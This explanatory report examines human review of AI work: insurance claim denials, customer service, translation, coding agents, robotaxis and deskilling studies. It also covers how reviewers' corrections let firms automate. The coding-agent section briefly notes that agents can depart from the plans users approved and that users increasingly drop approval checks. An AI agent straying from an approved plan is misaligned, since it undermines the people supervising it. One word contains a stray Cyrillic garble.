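Patients brought that lawsuit in July 2023. They argue that Cigna's policies promised decisions by a medical director. Cigna replies that medical directors did make the decisions, using PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case considerably in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had not used it on their claims, and none of the six had identified a term in their insurance plan that entitled them to payment. But the judge allowed the other three to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to its members. According to Courthouse News, he found that treating a decision as the medical director's merely because the director "pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language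 of the plan.

That ruling concerned what the plaintiffs had alleged, and the court has not yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to exchange arguments until March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. If the plaintiffs win, a promise that a doctor will decide would require more than a doctor's signature, which could have consequences well beyond Cigna.

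### Customer service at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, faced no comparable rule. In February 2024, it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. People had previously answered these chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, cut the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to less than 2, and satisfied customers about as well as people did.

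The figure of 700 measured work, and Klarna did not dismiss 700 of its own employees. It bought much of its customer service from contractors, whose job losses would not appear in Klarna's head count. Klarna's own workforce shrank from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 two years later, largely because it stopped replacing people who left. That fall covers every department, so customer service accounts for only part of it.

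In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, starting with a small trial in which remote workers could log in when they wanted. It also promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna's reversal counts against the idea that firms remove people step by step and never go back. The company had a strong incentive to save money and no legal duty to employ the agents, yet it decided it had gone too far. It restored access to a person for customers who wanted one, but the AI went on answering most of the others. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the reversal.

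All these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to go public for much of this period and had a reason to look like a leader in AI. Its admission that quality had suffered is more credible because it was embarrassing.

### Translators who correct machines

Translators have more often stayed in the process with a smaller job. They used to write the whole text from the original. In post-editing, which became common over the 2010s as machine translation improved, software writes a draft and the translator corrects it. Agencies usually pay less per word for this than for translation from scratch.

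In a made-up example, a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, for $40 an hour. If post-editing a machine draft pays 5 cents a word, the translator has to correct 800 words an hour to earn the same. That may be easy with a good draft, but a poor one can take nearly as long to fix as translating from scratch, and the translator bears the loss. Paying by the word also rewards skimming, so translators may spend less time checking even if the agency never asks them to.

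The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers and translators, surveyed its members in early 2024. Among the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. The survey didn't check these answers against invoices, and translators who had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

Employment data show a slower change. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets in which the use of Google Translate grew at different rates between 2010 and 2023. Where use rose by one percentage point more, translator employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs, a figure that counts jobs never created rather than layoffs. Most of the period came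 before ChatGPT, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of newer systems.

For most commercial texts, no law requires a translator to check the machine's draft. But American health regulations adopted in 2024 require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in some cases, such as when the text is critical to a patient's rights or when accuracy is essential. A clinic can still use unreviewed machine translation for a notice about parking.

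### Approving the work of coding agents

In software, programmers have sometimes shortened their own checks. Many coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change programs, ask the programmer for permission before they edit a file or run a command. Vendors make this human check the default, but users can usually switch it off.

Programmers asked to approve one request after another develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts. They may read the agent's plan and assume the agent will follow it, or assume that code is correct because it passes automated tests. These shortcuts are understandable, since reading every line could take longer than writing the code, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests only catch the faults that somebody thought to test for. Mitchell and colleagues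 draw on other people's research here and don't estimate how many faults get through.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent let it act without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). That may be a better use of their attention, but the agent no longer has to wait for them.

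Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the technology news site Decrypt. The company has some of the world's best AI and very expensive engineers, so one would expect it to have removed people from more of this work if that were easy. No general law required people to take part in these changes.

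However, "steer or contribute" would cover both an engineer who types a sentence of instructions and one who rewrites half the code. The figure also leaves out how long people spend on each change. If AI makes each change five times quicker, engineers could take part in 88% of changes and still have much less to do, unless the company makes many more changes. Software companies may well do that, because they usually have more software they want to build.

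### Robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have an unusually strong reason to remove people because a driver's wage is a large part of the cost of a taxi ride. During testing, each car carries a safety driver, a human on the loop who watches the road and can take over. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, first opened rides without anyone behind the wheel to the general public in October 2020, in the Phoenix area. Safety drivers therefore remained for more than a decade, even though the purpose of the business was to operate without them.

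People still help from a distance. In an unclear situation, such as a blocked road, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo says these workers give advice and don't drive the car. In early 2026 it told an American senator that about 70 of them were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per worker, whereas a safety driver in every car would mean 3,000 people per shift. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the saving, because the cars aren't all on the road at once and Waymo also employs people to clean, charge, repair and recover them.

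In 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, said that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car. The two figures are compatible, since the second includes many people who never assisted a car remotely. A company can quote its ratio of remote assistants to cars to show how far it has automated driving, but the number of operations workers per car is a better guide to how many jobs the service supports.

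In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. When its cars returned to the roads in 2024, they had people behind the wheel again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, so the restored role soon ended with the service.

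California's rules helped bring about both the removal of safety drivers and their return. The state issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver and without one, so a company must employ drivers until it qualifies to test without them, and it can lose that permission after a failure. Even a driverless car must have a communication link to a remote operator. Permit rules like these can delay the removal of people and sometimes reverse it, but unlike a fixed crew requirement for trains or aircraft, they give the company a way to eliminate the role.

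### New checking work in ordinary companies

Cigna, Klarna and Cruise all made headlines because something had gone wrong or because a chief executive had made a bold claim. An insurer whose doctors spend ten minutes on each denial doesn't make the news, and neither does a company that drops a check and never has reason to regret it. We therefore can't judge from famous cases how common each outcome is, and they probably make dramatic removals and reversals look more common than they are.

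*The evolution of work in early experiments with generative AI* (MIT Industrial Performance Center, 2026) looks at less dramatic cases from more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. The companies mostly used generative AI to speed up simple tasks that kept employees from more valuable work, to predict from experts' past writing what they would tell workers who needed several kinds of expert advice, and to help beginners do complex tasks as if they had more experience.

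In all these uses, professional and technical workers increasingly supervised a process they used to carry out by hand. So, at least at this early stage, the companies were creating human checks as well as cutting other work. The person who checks may not be the person whose work has shrunk. If an employee asks an AI system what the legal department would say, the employee is still in the loop but the lawyer may not be.

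Some of the new jobs involved tedious reading of AI-generated content, while others required workers to interpret information and work out what had gone wrong, which takes more skill. The study compares these with older supervisory jobs. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace tend to have interesting, well-paid work, while people who oversee factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those posts. Companies facing similar problems made different choices, which suggests that managers have some freedom to choose which kind of job they create.

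The study describes early experiments and doesn't show how long the checks will last. A company that has just introduced an AI system has good reason to watch it closely because the error rate is still unknown. The pressure to shorten the checks comes later, once the system has a track record and the reviewers have become a recurring cost.

### Passive automation at Yale

In passive automation, an employer doesn't replace people who leave, so it can cut jobs without announcing it or dismissing anyone. Local 34-UNITE HERE's *Artificial University* argues that this is happening at Yale University, where the union represents 3,933 clerical and technical workers.

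*Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) reports that in August 2024 Yale committed $150 million to AI over five years, and then introduced Clarity, a platform through which staff can use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Tamera Sternberger, who works in fundraising, used to spend weeks drafting and revising emails to donors. Sternberger's managers now direct this writing and produce almost all of it with AI, while Sternberger mostly organises events and moves equipment.

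Yale says that using AI is voluntary. Workers told the union about a compulsory training session, regular encouragement from managers and job advertisements that ask for experience with AI. One anonymous worker said that using it had become mandatory by April 2025. The union cites no rule that reserves these tasks for people, but its agreement requires 90 days' notice of technology that could substantially change its members' work. The union says Yale gave no such notice and has filed a grievance, which may go to arbitration.

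The membership figures are consistent with passive automation but don't establish it, because the union would probably have lost members even without Clarity. According to Deminne, membership peaked at 4,112 in April 2025 and then dropped sharply. If the figure of 3,933 counts the same group, the fall is 179 people, or about 4%. Yale had a reason unrelated to AI for the hiring freeze it imposed in June 2025 and the retirement incentive it offered the following April. It expected to pay about $300 million a year from July 2026 because of a higher federal tax on its endowment (Connecticut Public, 2025). Officials hoped to make most of their staff cuts by not replacing people who left, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Campus Clips*.

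Both explanations can be true. A budget cut gives a university a reason to leave posts empty, and AI may let it leave them empty for longer. This can happen even if AI does the work badly, because the remaining staff can make up the difference by working harder. The union's claim that AI is replacing people is therefore compatible with its claim that AI has sometimes made work slower and caused errors. One union member told a rally in October 2026 that she was doing the work of three people and using Clarity to cope.

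The union's survey doesn't settle the matter either. In March 2025, 719 of the 2,455 members who replied (29%) said their department used AI or automation. But the survey was done before membership began to fall, and this question was about use of the technology, not lost posts. The union also chose which workers' accounts to publish, and it released the report while negotiating a new contract. The існing contract, Yale University and Locals 34 and 35's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2022), runs until January 2027. Glesby's *Yale labor unions push for AI protections* (2026) describes the unions' concern about the future of human labour at the university. Deminne's article isn't independent confirmation, because Deminne belongs to UNITE HERE, according to the People's World author page *Renee Deminne* (2026).

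Comparing departments at Yale would give better evidence. The endowment tax puts pressure on the whole university, but some departments adopted AI earlier and more heavily than others. If these departments left more posts empty than departments with similar budget cuts and work, the case for passive automation would be much stronger.

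## Whether people keep, or ever gain, the skill the check needs

An employer that leaves a junior post empty saves a salary but loses someone who might have learned the work well enough to check it later. The people who stay may lose skill, because AI now does the tasks that kept them in practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described both problems in industrial plants and cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control and left people to deal with breakdowns.

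### Taking over from a machine that rarely fails

In Bainbridge's account, designers automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may no longer have them. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, and handling that takes more skill than normal running.

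A claims handler has less need for speed but may get just as little practice. A handler who spends five minutes on each claim reviews about 1,800 a month. If the AI gets 4% of them wrong, the handler has 72 mistakes a month to learn from. At an error rate of 0.5%, there are nine a month, and at one in 10,000, there are about two a year. Those two are likely to be unusual cases, since the AI already gets the familiar ones right.

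Bainbridge also doubted that people could stay alert for such rare events. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Laws that make reviewers document each decision could fail for the same reason.

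The damage may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand, and some people worried that the systems of the time were "riding on their skills", which their successors would never have learned. A human check can therefore work well for years and then get worse as the original staff retire, even if no individual worker has forgotten anything.

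Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. If so, an employer would have to spend the most on keeping reviewers competent when their checks prevent the fewest losses.

### Doctors who went back to working without AI

The best-known attempt to measure such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres used it only on some days, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

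The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

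The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI. The AI seems to have helped compared with days without it in the same period. But the doctors had found adenomas at a higher rate before they had AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI if the doctors in the comparison group have already come to depend on it.

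The most serious objection is that the doctors were much busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were rushing.

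The change may also have brought in different patients. The later group was somewhat younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, but it included more men, which raises it. The fall was about as large after adjusting for age and sex. The researchers could adjust less fully for why patients came, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

Most of the fall came from a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest drops. This could mean that AI made the most watchful doctors less watchful, or that their earlier rates were partly luck.

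Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have stopped searching as hard, a change they could perhaps reverse quickly. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors redirect their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably does one part for them. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply, three of the Polish study's researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

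One such trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

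The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the final measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose system breaks down for several months, but less so for a reviewer who works with AI every day. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have missed mostly less dangerous growths.

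A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish conditions because its doctors worked both with and without AI over three years. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In procedures without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates showed no significant change. The extra experience could have hidden some harm from AI, but a large loss of skill would be hard to reconcile with these results. Sánchez looked for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study.

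### Pilots and accountants

The evidence is stronger in aviation, which has a longer history of automation. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flying experience did. Bainbridge expected much the same, but the study compared different pilots at one time rather than following the same pilots as they lost practice.

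Pilots lose some skills more than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who let their minds wander while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. This is worrying for office work, because checking an insurance claim or a contract depends almost entirely on this kind of thinking.

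Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied the closest case to office work, a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the company withdrew the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that neither the workers nor their managers had properly recognised the loss while the software was in use.

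This study covers one firm and has no comparison group, but it shows a longer-lasting loss of skill than the colonoscopy studies do. It also shows why an employer may not notice the loss. The accounts had been coming out right, so nobody had a reason to ask whether the accountants could still produce them themselves. An employer who judges reviewers by the finished work would make the same mistake, because its quality may be due entirely to the AI.

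### Learning something new with AI

People who don't yet have a skill may fail to learn it if they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that would write all of the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

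The developers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written software needs most. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and that difference could be chance. Those without AI made more errors and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

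How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns, for which Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives these results:

| How the developer worked | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
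| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three about 69%, slightly more than the developers who had no AI. The seven who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything. If these patterns caused the difference, an employer could get most of the speed while its developers still learned.

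The groups are tiny, however, and the developers chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. Shen and Tamkin don't claim that the patterns caused the scores. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment therefore shows how working programmers pick up a new tool, not what happens to someone who learns to program with AI from the beginning.

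Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 beside the problems, with the solutions already loaded, and then lost it without warning for the last three. In the third experiment, the task was reading comprehension. The researchers measured how many of the final problems people solved and how many they skipped:

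| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions test | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fractions test | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone first took without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

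How people used AI seems to matter here too. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. But the 37 people in the AI group who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, although they had no more help than the comparison group. So at least part of the difference between these groups must come from who was in them or from chance.

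Liu and colleagues suspect that AI makes ordinary effort feel slow, so people give up sooner. That may matter less in a job than in this experiment, where people earned the same whether they solved the problems or skipped them. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again the next day.

The evidence on medical trainees is more hopeful. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found larger polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, the doctors were about as good at the end as at the start. Three of them did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues,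 2025) compared doctors trained with and without AI. Those who had learned with it later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

One possible reason for the difference is how much of the work the AI leaves to the learner. A colonoscopy system draws a box around a suspected polyp, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, judge the growth and remove it. Each box may also serve as feedback by showing the trainee where to look. A coding assistant can supply the entire answer, leaving the learner nothing to practise.

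Employers will find it hard to tell who has learned, and few test their junior staff without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI although only one has gained the skill behind it. Yao followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a programming site that can't prevent AI use, and linked them to the entrants of two international contests that ban it. The results fit the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and keep out those who use it as a substitute.

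### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues extend the problem from the individual to the whole economy. In what they call the "missing junior loop," juniors lose the routine work they learn from, and a shortage of expert checkers follows.

Their model treats expertise as a stock, like water in a tank. Learning fills it, while retirement and forgetting drain it. In a simplified form, with an illustrative weight of 0.3 on theory and 0.7 on practice,

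yearly change in expertise = theory^0.3 × practice^0.7 − share lost each year × expertise

The stock stops changing when the gains equal the losses. Setting the two equal gives

long-run expertise = theory^0.3 × practice^0.7 ÷ share lost each year

If AI removes 90% of people's practice, while theoretical training and the share of expertise lost each year stay the same, expertise falls to 0.1^0.7, or about 20% of its former level. If simulated cases then add practice worth 40% of the original amount to the remaining 10%, people get half as much practice as before, and expertise settles at 0.5^0.7, or about 62% of its former level. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the weights for a real occupation.

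The decline would be slow. If 3% of expertise disappears each year, about 79% of the original stock is left ten years after the cut in practice, and about half after thirty. An employer who stopped hiring juniors would save money immediately and might not run short of experts until a different manager was in charge. A company that does train juniors may lose them to a competitor that doesn't, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others.

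It is less clear that a fall to 20% would cause a shortage, because the need for people can fall too. The claims office that went from 40 people to 4 needs 90% fewer. If the 20% means a fifth as many experts, each as good as before, the office could still find enough, but if it means that each reviewer knows far less, the office has a problem however many it can hire. The equation doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the second seems closer to a workplace where juniors still have jobs but spend their time approving the AI's work.

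The model also assumes that routine work is a good way to learn. Some of it surely is, but a junior claims handler may learn little from the five-hundredth spoiled-food claim. If AI took over the repetitive cases and left juniors the instructive ones, expertise would fall less than the equation predicts. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI-generated practice to help people discover their talents and master skills faster. The outcome depends heavily on whether employers still hire beginners.

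### Whether firms are hiring fewer beginners

Some firms seem to be hiring fewer young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to it fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. By July 2025, employment of young software developers was almost 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in a similar way.

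Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared American firms that had advertised for people to integrate AI into their work with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopting firms relative to the others, while senior employment kept growing. The decline came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing more of them. This resembles passive automation, except that the unfilled jobs are junior ones.

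Other explanations are possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and had reason to slow hiring. An American tax change that took effect in 2022 also made software developers more expensive to employ. All three affected software, one of the fields most exposed to AI, so anyone simply comparing occupations could easily attribute their effects to AI.

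Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to address this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's staff equally. The pattern also remained when they left out technology companies. But a firm short of money may cut junior hiring first, because beginners take time to train and become productive only later. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from other firms in ways that affect whom they hire.

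In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys on AI chatbot use to official employment records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in exposed occupations (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). But an average over all workers can hide a loss among beginners, and Danish firms may have reacted differently from American ones. On balance, AI has probably contributed to weaker entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but these studies don't show how much of the decline it caused. They also cover AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

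They also don't show that hiring fewer beginners will lead to a shortage of experts. A young person who doesn't get a job at an insurer might learn similar skills at a smaller firm, or start two years later. The missing junior loop occurs only if the fall in hiring lasts and juniors have no other good way to learn.

### From a lower score to a lost job

Nearly all the experiments measure how well people do without AI soon after using it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data on AI at work mostly cover how people use the skills they already have, with much less on whether the next generation is acquiring skills. It doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. A lasting loss of skill is still an inference, and evidence from the accounting case and the flight simulators supports it better than any study of today's AI does.

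Surveys add little because they measure worry about losing skills. Scientific American reports that 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians in one survey were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. HR Dive (2026) reports that half the employees surveyed by GoTo, an IT company, said they depended on AI too much. People may be right to worry, but the accountants' experience suggests that they are poor judges of what they have forgotten.

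Pay could fall or rise. If anyone can do the check, employers have no reason to pay an expert's wage for it. If experts become scarce while companies still need them, those who remain could earn more. Bainbridge noticed a third possibility in automated plants, where operators whose work had become simple monitoring insisted on high pay as the last sign of their former status. They could do this only while they had the bargaining power.

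Losing skill can also end a reviewer's job sooner. In the earlier insurance example, the break-even error rate was 1.25% for a handler who catches 80% of errors. If that handler loses a fifth of this ability, roughly the relative fall in the Polish study, they catch 64% and the break-even rate rises to about 1.56%. If the AI's error rate halves every year, the check then stops paying for itself about four months earlier. A successor who never learned the work and catches only 20% of errors has a break-even rate of 5%, so the check stops paying for itself two years earlier than with the original handler at full skill.

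## How a model built with people can be used without them

Reviewers who keep their skill can still lose their role, because their corrections can train a model to work without them. A human-in-the-loop rule usually applies to a workflow, the steps an office follows to reach a decision. The model is a file of numbers that the company can copy into a workflow without such a rule. An insurer whose Australian office must have a person approve every claim could use that office's model to pay claims automatically in another country without breaking the rule.

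### From a suggestion to an automatic decision

Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 claims a month. An AI system suggests a decision on each claim and a reviewer makes the final one. The software logs both, which the insurer probably needs anyway for audits and complaints. After a few months, the insurer sorts the log by type of claim and finds that reviewers accepted 99% of the suggestions on some types, such as small claims for spoiled food after a confirmed power cut. These types make up 7,000 claims a month. The insurer sets the system to settle them automatically, which leaves 3,000 claims a month for people.

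Reviewers still change many of the model's suggestions on those 3,000 claims, and engineers use the changes to train it further. As the model improves, reviewers agree with it more often and more types of claim pass the 99% mark. If a third of the remaining claims pass that mark each month, people review 2,000 claims the next month, then 1,333, then 889.

At first, the work shrinks much less than the number of claims. If the 7,000 easy claims took one minute each to review and the 3,000 hard ones took 15, the reviewers spent 117 hours a month on the easy claims and 750 on the hard ones. Automating 70% of the claims therefore removes only about 13% of the work. The corrections reduce the need for reviewers more, because they let the model take over the slow claims. When 889 claims remain, the reviewers have 222 hours of work a month, about a quarter of what they started with.

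The insurer can then use the model in another department, sell another firm access to it, or install it abroad. If the new office opens without reviewers, nobody there loses a job, and nobody has to announce the end of human review.

Reuse can go wrong, though. The 99% figure describes one office's claims, and another country may have different policies, documents and kinds of fraud. A careful insurer would create some temporary jobs there by having people check the model's work for a while, as robotaxi companies do with safety drivers in a new city.

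The first office also stops getting corrections on the claims it has automated. Training the model on its own unreviewed decisions would teach it to repeat its mistakes, so people should still check a sample. Checking 2% of the 7,000 easy claims means reviewing 140 a month, which takes less than two and a half hours.

### When agreement hides mistakes

Reviewers can agree with an AI system 99% of the time even if it is wrong much more than 1% of the time. Suppose it gets 350 of the 7,000 easy claims wrong, or 5%, and hurried reviewers correct only 70 of those errors. They accept the other 6,930 suggestions, so the log shows 99% agreement. The log would show the same figure if the system got only 70 claims wrong and reviewers caught every mistake.

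If the insurer automates these claims, 350 mistakes a month reach customers in the first case and 70 in the second. The insurer can't tell from the log which to expect. To find out, it could give 500 of the claims to experienced handlers without showing them the AI's suggestions. If the handlers are accurate, they will disagree with the AI on about 25 claims in the first case and about five in the second. At 30 minutes a claim, the test would take 250 hours, so an insurer that is automating to save money may be tempted to skip it.

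This puts reviewers in an awkward position, because approving suggestions without reading them makes their role look unnecessary, while correcting the AI carefully gives the engineers better training data.

### The codifier's curse

Catalini and colleagues call this second problem the "codifier's curse". Whereas the missing junior loop reduces the number of future experts, the codifier's curse turns the knowledge of today's experts into something a company can own and copy. In their model, the stock of knowledge available for automation grows in two ways:

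growth in knowledge = (research productivity × existing knowledge × research effort) + (capture rate × time experts spend steering and checking)

The first part is deliberate research, and the second, the extraction term, is a by-product of experts' normal work. The capture rate measures how efficiently digital systems record what experts do when they step in. If experts spend 1,000 hours a month checking and the capture rate is 0.2, they add 200 units of knowledge. If better recording raised the rate to 0.6, the same hours would add 600 units.

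A log of a reviewer's approvals and rejections captures little of their work unless it also includes which documents they opened, what they changed and why. Some of the American bills described earlier would require reviewers to gather their own evidence, and some rules require them to document their decisions. Such requirements make it easier to see whether a reviewer has thought about a case. The resulting records would also be excellent training data, so rules that make human review more meaningful could also make it easier to automate.

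Experts might respond by refusing to contribute. Catalini and colleagues compare the experts' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a company offers 50 experts $10,000 each to help train a system and needs at least 40 of them. Once the system works, each of the 50 will lose $60,000 in future income. If all 50 accept, each ends up $50,000 worse off. If one refuses, the company still has 49, and the expert who refused loses $60,000 instead of $50,000. The project stops only if at least 11 experts refuse together.

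A union could organise those eleven, but the company might then find experts in another country. Catalini and colleagues think it usually could, because the necessary experience is rarely unique to one person. An employee who reviews claims has even less choice than a freelance expert, because the employee supplies the data by reviewing the claims.

### Corrections that teach little

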